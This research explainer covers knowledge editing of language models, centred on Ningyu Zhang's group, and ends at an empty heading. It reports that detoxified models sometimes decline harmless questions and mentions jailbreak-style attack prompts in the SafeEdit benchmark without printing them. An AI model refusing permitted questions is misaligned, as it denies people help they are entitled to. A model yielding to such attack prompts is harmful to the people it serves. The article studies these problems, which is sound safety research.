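# Ningyu Zhang on the limits and risks of knowledge editing for safer language models

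## Who Ningyu Zhang is and how knowledge editing works

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a chosen fact or behaviour of a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of what it can recall comes from training documents that stop at some date, so it keeps giving old answers when facts later change. It may also repeat errors from those documents, disclose private details or comply with harmful requests. Retraining can fix these faults, but it takes a lot of time and computing power. Around 2020, researchers began to propose small, direct corrections instead. Many of their methods alter a small share of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

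Ningyu Zhang of Zhejiang University in China leads ZJUNLP, a research group that builds widely used tools for knowledge editing. The group has also published some of the evidence on how edits go wrong. This makes Zhang a useful guide to whether editing can make language models safer, because the group reports these problems despite having an interest in the method's success.

### Zhang's post and output

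Zhang is an associate professor and doctoral supervisor, according to *Ningyu Zhang*, a 2025 speaker profile on the conference-talk site Underline. Much of Zhang's work before knowledge editing was on knowledge graphs, databases that hold facts as links between people, places and things. The group now has a second senior figure, Shumin Deng. *人工智能学院科研团队情况介绍表*, an overview of research teams in Zhejiang University's AI school, names Deng as the group's head within that school and lists the editing toolkit EasyEdit among the group's main results.

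Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the *EasyEdit* toolkit, with Zhang as corresponding author. It puts many editing methods behind one interface. A user picks a model, a method and a new answer, and the software makes the edit and scores it. The code had 2,723 stars on GitHub by late February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, and the developers released a major upgrade in July 2026, according to EasyEdit's release notes.

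The same group wrote two overviews of the field. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), with Zhang as last and corresponding author, compared the main methods under equal conditions. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field at length and assembled six datasets into a benchmark, KnowEdit. Zhang also taught the subject with Yunzhi Yao and Shumin Deng in two conference tutorials. *Editing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2023) outlines a three-hour session, and *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2024) outlines a half-day one.

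The group has since partly moved on to other topics. *EasyEdit2* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a successor toolkit for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Most of the 2026 papers listed under the name Ningyu Zhang in the ACL Anthology, an online library of language-technology research, are about AI agents, and two are about steering.

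### How a model stores a fact

Current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers through which the text passes as lists of numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's numbers separately. Leaving out a constant term, the feed-forward part takes an input x and computes

k = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), then v = Wk,

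where W₁ and W are weight matrices, b₁ is a list of constants and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Zhang and colleagues draw on Mor Geva's research, which treats this part as a memory of keys and values. The first matrix responds to patterns in the input, and its response k works as a key. The second matrix turns the key into a value v, which makes certain next words more likely. In this view, a prompt about the president of the United States produces a key for the United States, and the resulting value makes the president's name more likely.

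This picture is probably too simple, and some researchers deny that these neurons "store" facts in any ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues also ran a small check using causal tracing, a technique that estimates which internal states matter most for an answer. It pointed to roughly the same layers for two unrelated facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP: that it came from Japan and what type of group it was. Tracing seemed to locate SMAP rather than the specific fact. If that holds generally, an edit aimed at one fact about a subject is made in the same place as the model's other facts about it.

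### One edit, step by step

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A model whose training ended in early 2024 would hold (United States, president, Joe Biden). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, giving (United States, president, Donald Trump). EasyEdit includes a notebook that makes this edit and then reverses it.

Yao and colleagues define the goal formally. Let f be the original model, f′ the edited one, xₑ the question to edit and yₑ the new answer. Then

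- f′(x) = yₑ for every input x within the scope of the edit, which usually means xₑ and its rephrasings;
- f′(x) = f(x) for every input outside that scope.

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, shows how a method pursues this goal through the weights. Causal tracing first picks a layer. For the prompt "The president of the United States is", ROME reads off the key k* that the subject produces there. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Donald Trump". What remains is to alter the layer's second matrix so that k* yields v* while other keys yield nearly what they did before:

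minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*.

K and V are the keys and values of the model's other knowledge, and W′ is the new matrix. The constraint makes W′ store the new fact, and the minimised quantity measures how much the edit disturbs the other knowledge. The disturbance can be small, but the formula does not make it zero. Solving for W′ also requires inverting a matrix, which is not always possible. Yao and colleagues tested ROME on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. After editing, GPT-NeoX-20B gave the target answer 99.34% of the time, but OPT-13B did so only 22.23% of the time because the inversion fails on that model.

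Other methods change the weights in different ways. Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) continues training on the new answer with every other layer frozen. A later variant, FT-M, trains the same layer with a more conventional objective. MEND trains a small network in advance to convert the correction that ordinary fine-tuning would make into a more compact weight change. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

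Some methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory, and a classifier determines whether a question falls under one of them. If it does, a second, smaller model answers. IKE and ICE put the new fact into the prompt, which in ICE begins with "Imagine that" followed by the fact. T-Patcher and GRACE attach extra components to the model that act only on relevant inputs.

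### Four ways to judge an edit

*Edit success* is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question and its paraphrases. In the running example, the model should name Trump whether the user asks who the president is or who holds the presidency.

*Portability* is how often the model uses the new fact correctly in related questions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, when the president changes, the model's answer to who the First Lady is must also change, from Jill Biden to Melania Trump. The test also covers other names for the subject, such as "the USA", and reversed questions, such as which office Trump holds.

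*Locality* is how often the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit. The edit should not change its answers about the capital of the United States or the president of France.

*General ability* is performance on broad tasks that have nothing to do with the edit, such as answering trivia questions or summarizing news.

Portability and locality conflict, and the formal definitions do not specify the boundary between them. The 2024 survey's definition requires all knowledge other than the edited fact to stay the same. Taken literally, that would forbid the model from updating who the First Lady is after an edit changes the president. A usable definition has to say which other facts should change with an edit, and nobody has listed these for most facts.

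The following scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who edited facts about well-known subjects in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. They revised the scores in November 2024 after fixing errors in EasyEdit's versions of ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | Where the change goes | Edit success (%) | Portability (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | One layer | 45.15 | 33.60 | 50.48 |
| FT-M | One layer | 100.00 | 74.36 | 76.76 |
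| MEND | Several layers, through a helper network | 80.03 | 52.01 | 94.38 |
| ROME | One matrix | 98.57 | 55.92 | 51.97 |
| MEMIT | Matrices in several layers | 98.05 | 58.56 | 46.62 |
| SERAC | Separate memory and model | 99.99 | 76.07 | 98.96 |
| ICE | The prompt | 69.83 | 45.32 | 32.38 |

ROME almost always installs the new answer, but it scores only about 56% on related questions and changes nearly half of the answers that should have stayed the same. Surprisingly, FT-M, which simply fine-tunes one layer with a better objective, beats ROME and MEMIT on all three measures.

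Locality scores depend on which questions count as unrelated, so a high score can come from an easy test as well as a clean edit. For ROME on ZsRE, EasyEdit's documentation lists a locality of 99.63% in one table and 53.67% in another. The lower figure comes from KnowEdit. The group collected new locality questions for it, which probably explains most of the difference.

To test how editing affects general ability, Zhang and colleagues made five edits in a row and then ran standard benchmarks. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the unedited model scored 45.39. It scored 45.19 after editing with ROME, but only 34.60 after editing with FT-L. Because the test used only five edits, it is weak evidence of how a model would perform after hundreds of corrections.

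### Why editing appealed to people working on safety

Chat models get most of their safe behaviour from alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All three methods normally need many examples. Editing is a repair made after this training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, edited Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already been through RLHF.

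EasyEdit's developers advertise knowledge edits that take around five seconds. By their figures, ROME needs about 31 GB of graphics memory on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 60 GB for fine-tuning. They say a single example is usually enough for detoxification, which here means making a model give safe answers to harmful requests. Editing is also meant to let a developer who finds one dangerous answer, or one person's home address, target that item and leave the rest of the model alone. In their 2024 tutorial, Zhang and colleagues presented this ability to discard harmful material as a viable way to address security and privacy problems.

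The remaining attraction is that a change to the weights should last. An edit stays in the model when someone downloads it, whereas they can leave out an external filter or a safety instruction in the prompt. In the 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues claim that users cannot circumvent such changes even with access to the weights. That is too strong, because anyone who holds the weights can edit them again, as EasyEdit's own notebook does when it puts Biden back.

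Knowledge editing remains one of the methods for making language models safer. *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* (2026), a tutorial at the main computational linguistics conference, covers it alongside machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, and interventions made while a model runs.

### Zhang's four claims and who wrote them

Zhang makes four claims about knowledge editing as a safety tool. An edit can disturb a model's other knowledge and abilities in ways that are hard to trace. An edited model that gives the new answer often fails to apply it to related questions. People can misuse the same techniques to make a model produce harmful content. Building responsible models will therefore require safeguards besides editing.

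These are Zhang's own words to varying degrees. The 2024 survey has 22 authors, and according to its contribution note, Zhang drafted the introduction and conclusion, Yao drafted the background, methods and applications, and Yao and Zekun Xi drafted the experiments and analysis. Zhang therefore drafted the conclusion's comparison of editing to neurosurgery, where the effects on other functions are hard to assess in full, and its call for a combination of safeguards. The blunter remark that side effects are "not under control" comes from the methods chapter, which Yao drafted.

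The finding of low portability comes from the group, since it appears in the chapter by Yao and Xi. Zhang's conclusion contains a related but broader doubt about whether methods that shift a model's output probabilities "truly constitute successful or useful edits". The warning about misuse appears in the 2024 tutorial outline under the names of all three presenters.

In both years, the tutorial schedule lists Zhang as due to present the introduction and the closing half-hour on main issues and opportunities. Zhang and colleagues list the topics of the 2023 closing session, which include failures on questions that take several steps of reasoning and problems of locality, robustness and safety. The schedules don't record what Zhang said. Zhang is also last or corresponding author on many papers. That position signals responsibility for the work but doesn't show who wrote a particular sentence,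 so the findings are best credited to the group.

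## Damage to other knowledge and to general ability

Zhang's first claim, that an edit can disturb a model's other knowledge and abilities, goes back to experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested four methods that change weights: single-layer fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. The tests used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the tests still apply.

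Earlier evaluations mostly tested each edit by itself. Zhoubo Li and colleagues looked for two kinds of harm that such tests miss. *Knowledge conflict* occurs when two edits leave the model with contradictory facts. *Knowledge distortion* occurs when an edit changes how likely the model is to give other correct answers to the same question.

### Edits that contradict each other

Suppose a model stores Pierre as Marie's husband. One edit changes her husband to Jacques, and a second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Both edits concern Jacques's marriage, so the later one should override the earlier one. But the edited model may still complete "Jacques is the husband of" with "Marie".

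The *conflict score* is the share of such pairs in which the edited model assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one. The explicit version tests the relation in the second edit, using the question of who Jacques's wife is. The implicit version tests the relation in the first edit, by checking whether "Maurice's husband is Jacques" has become more probable than "Marie's husband is Jacques". On GPT-J, ROME succeeded on 100% of single edits, but on reversed pairs it scored 56.84% on the explicit version and 0% on the implicit one. MEMIT also scored 0% on the implicit version, and fine-tuning and MEND both scored below 7%.

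ROME fails here because it derives its key from the subject of the sentence. It stores the first edit under a key for Marie and the second under a key for Jacques, so the second doesn't overwrite the first. After the second edit, the probability of the old fact had fallen by only 0.06%. When both edits had the same subject, ROME ranked the newer answer first 99.80% of the time.

The 0% therefore reflects a failure of portability more than damage to stored knowledge, because the second edit does not carry over to its own reverse. A careful operator could avoid this by editing the fact in both directions. Zhoubo Li and colleagues suggest checking new edits for conflicts against logical rules or a knowledge graph.

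Their second set of pairs gives better evidence of damage. One edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the next changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The two are connected by a third fact, that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare, which neither edit targets and which should survive. On GPT-J, ROME cut the probability of these connecting facts by 81.02%, MEMIT by 64.51%, and MEND, the mildest method, by 42.95%. In the Shakespeare example, the damaged fact has the same subject as the second edit. That fits the researchers' later check on the pop group SMAP, in which causal tracing seemed to locate the subject rather than the particular fact.

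### Making an edit and undoing it

To measure distortion, Zhoubo Li and colleagues chose questions with several right answers, such as where James J. Lovelace studied, for which their dataset lists five institutions. They edited the model to replace one right answer with a wrong one, then edited it again to restore the right answer. A method that caused no distortion would return the model to its original state.

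The *ignore rate* counts how many of the other right answers have become less likely:

IR = (number of right answers o ≠ o₁ for which p_after(o) < p_before(o)) ÷ (number of right answers − 1).

Suppose a question has five right answers. Before the two edits, the four answers other than o₁ had probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Afterwards, they have probabilities of 0.11, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.01. Three of the four have fallen, so the ignore rate is 75%.

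The table gives the results for GPT-J. The right answer that is put back, o₁, is close in meaning to the other right answers in the easy half of the dataset but not in the hard half.

| Method | Edit success, easy (%) | Ignore rate, easy (%) | Edit success, hard (%) | Ignore rate, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.66 | 67.35 | 99.80 | 78.98 |
| MEMIT | 99.52 | 56.91 | 99.72 | 72.03 |
| MEMIT with multi-label editing | 93.96 | 2.48 | 80.34 | 3.84 |

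The group's remedy is multi-label editing, which writes several right answers into the model together so that the restored answer does not displace the others. The ignore rate falls almost to zero, partly because the method trains on answers that the test then checks. However, edit success drops by about 6 points on the easy half and 19 on the hard half, and someone must list the other right answers in advance.

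The ignore rate is crude because it counts a tiny fall in probability the same as a total loss. A small random disturbance would lower the probability of about half of the answers anyway, and MEMIT's 56.91% is not far above that. The hard-half figures are more convincing, and a second measure supports them. On the hard half, the distance between the model's probabilities before and after the round trip was 13.50 for MEMIT and 2.72 with the remedy, so most of the shift was avoidable.

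The abstract's claim that editing can "irrevocably warp" a model's knowledge is too strong. The test shows that a second edit does not cleanly undo the first, but a developer who has kept a copy of the original weights can reload them. Zhang and colleagues also note in their 2024 survey that some methods, such as T-Patcher and IKE, are easy to reverse. The problem becomes serious when a developer has made hundreds of edits and wants to withdraw one while keeping the others.

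### General ability after five edits and after a thousand

The survey's five-edit test used Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Apart from FT-L's drop on TriviaQA, benchmark scores barely changed. The steady MMLU scores are uninformative, however, because the unedited model scored only 6.87 on this four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give about 25. The test software was probably misreading the model's answers.

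Zhang and colleagues then applied up to 1,000 edits in sequence, mixing facts from three datasets. They compared FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. By 1,000 edits all three had dropped steeply on every measure, and only AdaLoRA had stayed fairly stable for the first 100 or so. The group suggests that this happens because the methods change the same few layers for every fact and rely on calculations from the original model, which no longer describe the model after many edits. The survey's revision note mentions new scores only for the main results table, so this test probably used the faulty version of the code, and ROME's scores may be somewhat too low.

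That experiment measured only the edits and nearby facts. Li, Liu and colleagues, working independently of Zhang's group, tested broader tasks in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024). They edited Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several older models, then tested them on knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. With most methods, the models kept these abilities for fewer than 20 edits. With PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, they kept them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

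Larger models lost ability more slowly under ROME, though size made little difference under MEMIT. Models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly. Qi Li and colleagues also conclude that a few dozen edits weaken safety, but their evidence for this is thin. Scores on truthfulness and on recognizing toxic text fell at first, then many rose at 100 edits. The researchers suspect that the model's knowledge had broken down by then, which would make the higher scores hard to interpret as a sign of safety.

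### Erasing private data

The survey also tested editing on a task similar to what safety teams might want. Its Sanitation dataset contains questions such as "What is John Smith's address?", which the edited model should answer with "I don't know" while answering other questions as before. On Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME suppressed 85% of the targets but preserved only 50.31% of the unrelated answers. MEMIT preserved 67.47% but suppressed fewer than half of the targets. SERAC preserved all the unrelated answers but suppressed none of the targets. MEND also suppressed none, and it changed nearly 95% of the unrelated answers.

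None of the eight methods compared removed the private answers without damaging other knowledge. Even ROME's 85% may overstate its success, because it measures how often the model replied "I don't know", which is a weaker result than showing that the address is gone from the weights.

### Why models collapse, and the repairs

Later work explains much of the collapse. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), including Zhang, tracked the norm of the edited matrix, which measures the overall size of its numbers. In GPT2-XL, a run of ROME edits raised the norm by 317% and MEMIT raised it by 61%, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. In their account, each edit adds some noise along with the new fact, and the noise builds up.

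Xu and colleagues' remedy, Editing Anchor Compression, shrinks each edit. ROME writes a fact as a long list of numbers, v*. Editing Anchor Compression keeps only the entries that matter most for the new answer, sets the rest to zero, and retrains those it kept with a penalty on large values. On GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B this preserved over 70% of general ability, but they report that performance still fell when the number of edits was high.

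*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) explains why a growing norm does harm. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so if the edited layers produce ever larger outputs, they outweigh the others. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total size of all the outputs. The paper also reports that editing makes models overconfident. The unedited Llama 3 recalled facts with an average probability of 0.49, but a batch version of ROME raised the probability of edited facts to 0.99.

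Their method, ENCORE, deals with both problems. It stops optimizing an edit as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one, and it adds a third term to the quantity that MEMIT minimises:

λ₁‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖W′ − W‖².

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. The first term preserves the outputs for existing keys K₀, and the second makes the new keys K₁ produce the new values V₁. The added third term penalises any change from the original weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. With this change, Llama 3 8B went through 10,000 edits without a noticeable loss on six broad benchmarks.

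In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Chi Zhang, Mengqi Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of independent mappings, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each mapping takes an input direction vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ and outputs it along uᵢ. A small set of the strongest mappings, holding 5% of the total strength, recovered about 62.6% of Llama 3's performance on language tests. Disturbing the strongest mappings also did the most harm. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions gradually turned away from their original positions as the model's abilities collapsed.

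Their repair, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that touches those directions. Without it, MEMIT ruined Llama 3's general ability after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit, a 2024 method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, did so after 8,000. With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86.34% of their performance after 10,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reports preserving general abilities on Llama 3 8B by limiting how far the edited model departs from the original.

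These successes are less of a reversal than they appear, because ENCORE and REVIVE made their 10,000 edits in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 100 times. The models that stopped producing text in the tests by Qi Li and colleagues had been edited one change at a time. Grouping edits seems to matter a good deal. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing preserves general ability better than sequential methods that take earlier edits into account, and that those do better than methods that ignore them. A developer may therefore do best to collect corrections and apply them together to the original model.

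### What the repairs leave damaged

The repaired methods still disturb facts close to the edited ones. The *neighbourhood score* measures how well a method preserves these nearby facts. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits on CounterFact, a standard set of invented facts.

| Model | Edit score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.02 | 89.73 | Chi Zhang and colleagues |
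| MEMIT | 49.68 | 51.31 | Gupta and colleagues |
| ENCORE | 88.77 | 60.07 | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.62 | 62.17 | Chi Zhang and colleagues |

Both scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a ruined model scores near 50%, as MEMIT does. On neighbouring facts, the two repaired versions score closer to the ruined model than to the unedited one. This comparison combines results from two papers, but they agree closely. General ability can apparently survive thousands of edits even when much of the knowledge around those edits is lost.

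Collapse also remains common. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that on GPT2-XL, MEMIT and two methods meant for long sequences, PRUNE and RECT, finished with no successful edits on ZsRE. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five pairings of model and method, running MEMIT and AlphaEdit through EasyEdit. After 1,000 edits, three of the five scored no better than guessing on MMLU. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, although AlphaEdit did not fail on Llama 3 until 8,000 edits. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal, so the usual editing scores did not reveal the damage. However, Anand prepared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with fewer text samples than recommended, which may have made them less stable.

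Anand also found damage that MMLU misses. Editing Qwen with a gently tuned fine-tuning method left its MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. But when the model used retrieved documents to answer questions about subjects that no edit had touched, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Accuracy after editing with MEMIT fell to 45.4%. Both drops occurred because the edited models were worse at judging which document to trust. The test was deliberately severe, with one correct document and two misleading ones for every question. Zhang's group had warned about this kind of remote side effect in 2023, and Anand found it in a much newer model.

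Particular editing methods caused models to collapse after a few dozen or a few hundred edits, and developers can largely avoid this on models of about 8 billion parameters. No repair tested so far has eliminated the damage to neighbouring knowledge. A handful of edits probably does little harm to general ability, but anyone using editing for safety should also test the edited model on tasks unrelated to the edits.

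## How far edits generalize, from facts to refusals

Zhang's group has tested editing as a way to correct both facts and harmful answers. An edit that corrects a fact should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. After an edit corrects a harmful answer, the model should refuse other harmful requests but still answer harmless ones.

### Corrected facts and the questions that depend on them

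Earlier tests of generalization mostly reworded the edited question. In 2023 Yao and colleagues introduced three harder tests of portability, which used other names for the subject, reversed questions, and questions that need one more step of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should then answer that he studied in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. The researchers kept a question of this last kind only if the model could already supply the connecting fact, such as where the University of Michigan is.

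The table gives the share of correct answers on GPT-J, with the best method on the extra-step questions first.

| Method | One further step (%) | Reversed question (%) | Other name for the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 55.38 | 92.96 | 88.77 |
| MEMIT | 52.74 | 47.67 | 27.73 |
| ROME | 50.91 | 46.42 | 37.42 |
| MEND | 11.34 | 0.00 | 42.45 |
| SERAC | 5.53 | 1.30 | 17.79 |
| T-Patcher | 3.10 | 33.62 | 96.65 |
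| FT-L | 1.34 | 8.05 | 72.96 |

No method passed 56% on questions that required a further step of reasoning. ROME did worst when the question used a different name for the subject, probably because it ties the new fact to the subject's wording. A larger model did not help much, and ROME scored 51.03% on the extra-step questions with GPT-NeoX-20B.

The group's 2024 survey found a similar gap on Llama 2 7B Chat. On facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database, ROME had an edit success of 97.18% but a portability of 55.25%. FT-M had the highest portability, at 65.44%. This matters for safety because people rarely ask for a fact in the same form a developer used to correct it. After a developer corrects a drug's maximum dose, for example, a model could still give the wrong number of tablets.

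### Why edits miss multi-step questions

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One of their edits changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The model should then name London as the capital of Mathews's country. It answered "Moscow" after editing with MEMIT and "Birmingham" after editing with AlphaEdit.

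In their account, a model handles such a question in stages. Early layers identify the connecting item, here the country. Middle layers carry the country and the unresolved relation, "capital of", to the last word of the prompt. Later layers then produce the answer.

To check this, the researchers replaced the connecting item in the model's internal state. For a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they swapped France for China and checked whether the model answered "Renminbi". Such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 85.35% of cases on Llama 3 and 97.29% on Qwen2.5. Swapping the relation worked only about 56% of the time, so the evidence for that part is weaker.

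This explains why the layer matters. ROME and MEMIT edit early layers, and their edits take effect when the subject passes through those layers. If the edited fact is the second step, its subject may emerge only after those layers, so the model uses the old fact. WISE, another method from Zhang's group, edits late layers, so the model may finish the first step before it reaches the edit. Consistent with this account, ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first.

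Some of the difficulty with multi-step questions exists before editing. Unedited Llama 3 8B scored 79.0% on the individual steps in MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with two to four steps, but only 27.0% on the full questions. A model that struggles to combine facts it learned in training will also struggle to combine edited ones.

### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) trains the model on small puzzles that require the new fact. Suppose an edit changes a person's citizenship to Japanese. In one puzzle, three people wear different colours and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it needs the fact in its later layers. In another, Japan is on page 6 of a book and the model must give the page that covers the person's country, so it has to recall the fact and then use it. The training adjusts small matrices added to every layer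 (a technique called LoRA) and also uses plain statements of the fact.

On the main version of MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B answered 57.3% of multi-step questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 27.6% after LoRA training on the plain fact, 17.6% after ROME and 11.5% after MEMIT. Scores on four general benchmarks barely changed. The gain over plain LoRA was smaller on Llama 3 70B, where CaKE scored 65.4% and LoRA 53.2%. Larger models may need less help to connect a new fact with information they already contain.

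However, the same CaKE-edited Llama 3 8B got 90.6% of the single steps right, so on a third of the questions it could recall the fact but didn't use it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a similar gap for CaKE on GPT-J, with 85.3% on single steps and 56.3% on multi-step questions. In the CaKE paper, Yao and colleagues studied only direct answers, not models that write out their reasoning first.

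Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested a model of that kind, Qwen3-32B. After AlphaEdit, it gave the new answer to 97.6% of the edited questions but solved only 17.6% of the multi-step ones. ROME and MEMIT did worse. When it reasoned step by step, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to only 35.5% of the edited questions. An edit can therefore look successful in a quick test but fail once the model starts to reason.

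Gao and colleagues' own method starts with a short background story that makes the new fact plausible. The model writes multi-step questions that depend on the fact, and a copy with access to the story answers them. Training then minimises

KL( p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q) ),

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, q is a question, r is a response and c is the story. The copy that sees the story has distribution p, and the model in training, which usually does not see it, has distribution p′. To match the copy, the model has to absorb the fact.

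This raised the multi-step score to 89.0% for direct answers. Training on the copy's written reasoning as well gave 83.0% when the model reasoned step by step. Most of the gain came from the multi-step questions, since the same procedure with single-step questions reached only 36.0% for direct answers. These scores are not comparable with CaKE's, because Gao and colleagues removed questions that the unedited model could not answer from its original knowledge. Still, they are strong evidence that a model can learn to use a new fact, though this takes a small training run rather than the quick, local correction that made editing attractive.

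### DINM, an edit that teaches refusal

ROME and MEMIT need a subject to edit, such as a person or a country. A harmful request usually has no such subject, particularly inside an attack prompt, which uses role-play or pressure to try to get around a model's safety training. Wang, Zhang (a corresponding author) and colleagues therefore designed a separate method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024).

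DINM needs one harmful prompt X, a safe response and an unsafe response. It compares the model's internal states h for the two responses and picks the layer where they differ most:

ℓ* = the layer ℓ that maximises ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖.

It then freezes the whole model except for the second feed-forward matrix in that layer, the same type of matrix that ROME edits. Over ten training steps, it adjusts this matrix to reduce

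L = 0.1 × L_edit + L_keep, where

- L_edit = −log P′(safe response | X, S);
- L_keep = KL( P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S) ).

P is the original model and P′ is the edited one. L_edit falls as the safe response becomes more likely. L_keep penalizes changes to the model's response to one harmless question, q. S is a short instruction to answer reasonable requests correctly. DINM adds it to the end of every prompt, including prompts to the finished model.

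To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, such as illegal activity, bias and privacy. The researchers combined these with 48 attack prompts. The test set has 1,350 of these combinations, and a classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe with about 97% accuracy.

*Defence success* is the share of safe responses to the prompt used for the edit. *Generalized defence* averages the results of four other tests: the same question without the attack, the same question with a different attack, a different question with the same attack, and a different question with a different attack. DINM raised average generalized defence from 43.51% to 86.74% on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral 7B, while single-layer fine-tuning reached 74.04% and 57.38%. An edit made with an example from one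 category also protected against the other eight, so DINM seems to strengthen refusal in general instead of removing one piece of harmful knowledge.

Editing also made the models less useful. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and declined to answer. They also tended to repeat the same sentence. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 55.15% to 53.37% on Llama 2 and from 51.24% to 47.53% on Mistral. Mistral's summarization score dropped by about a fifth. Wang and colleagues call the overall impact relatively minor, but these scores come from a single edit based on a question about selling stolen art.

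### How much of the gain comes from the edit

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of DINM one at a time. The averages below cover defence success and the four generalization tests. The hardest of these tests, "new request", changes both the question and the attack.

| Version | Llama 2, average (%) | Llama 2, new request (%) | Mistral, average (%) | Mistral, new request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
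| Unedited model | 43.70 | 21.15 | 46.10 | 48.70 |
| Added instruction, no edit | 64.75 | 55.33 | 71.64 | 74.81 |
| Edit, no added instruction | 81.74 | 52.17 | 80.33 | 60.60 |
| Edit and instruction, no penalty | 89.96 | 76.67 | 97.40 | 93.37 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 77.54 | 96.55 | 93.59 |

The added instruction alone produced about half of the total gain in the averages. On new requests it beat the edit alone by 3 points on Llama 2 and 14 on Mistral. This weakens the argument that an edit lasts because it is in the weights. Anyone running the model can leave out the instruction, which would remove much of DINM's protection against unfamiliar attacks.

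The penalty for changing harmless answers made almost no difference. Removing it slightly improved average defence on both models, while TriviaQA scores rose on Llama 2 and fell on Mistral, in each case by less than 1.5 points. One harmless question is probably too little to teach a model which requests it should still answer.

The choice of layer mattered more. Average defence on Mistral dropped from 96.55% to 67.88% when the researchers edited layer 1, and to 77.57% when they edited layer 31. But DINM's search picked layer 32, the last one, for every test case on Mistral. Always editing the last layer would have worked equally well there, so the result is weak evidence that DINM finds where a particular harm is stored.

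### The comparison with SFT and DPO

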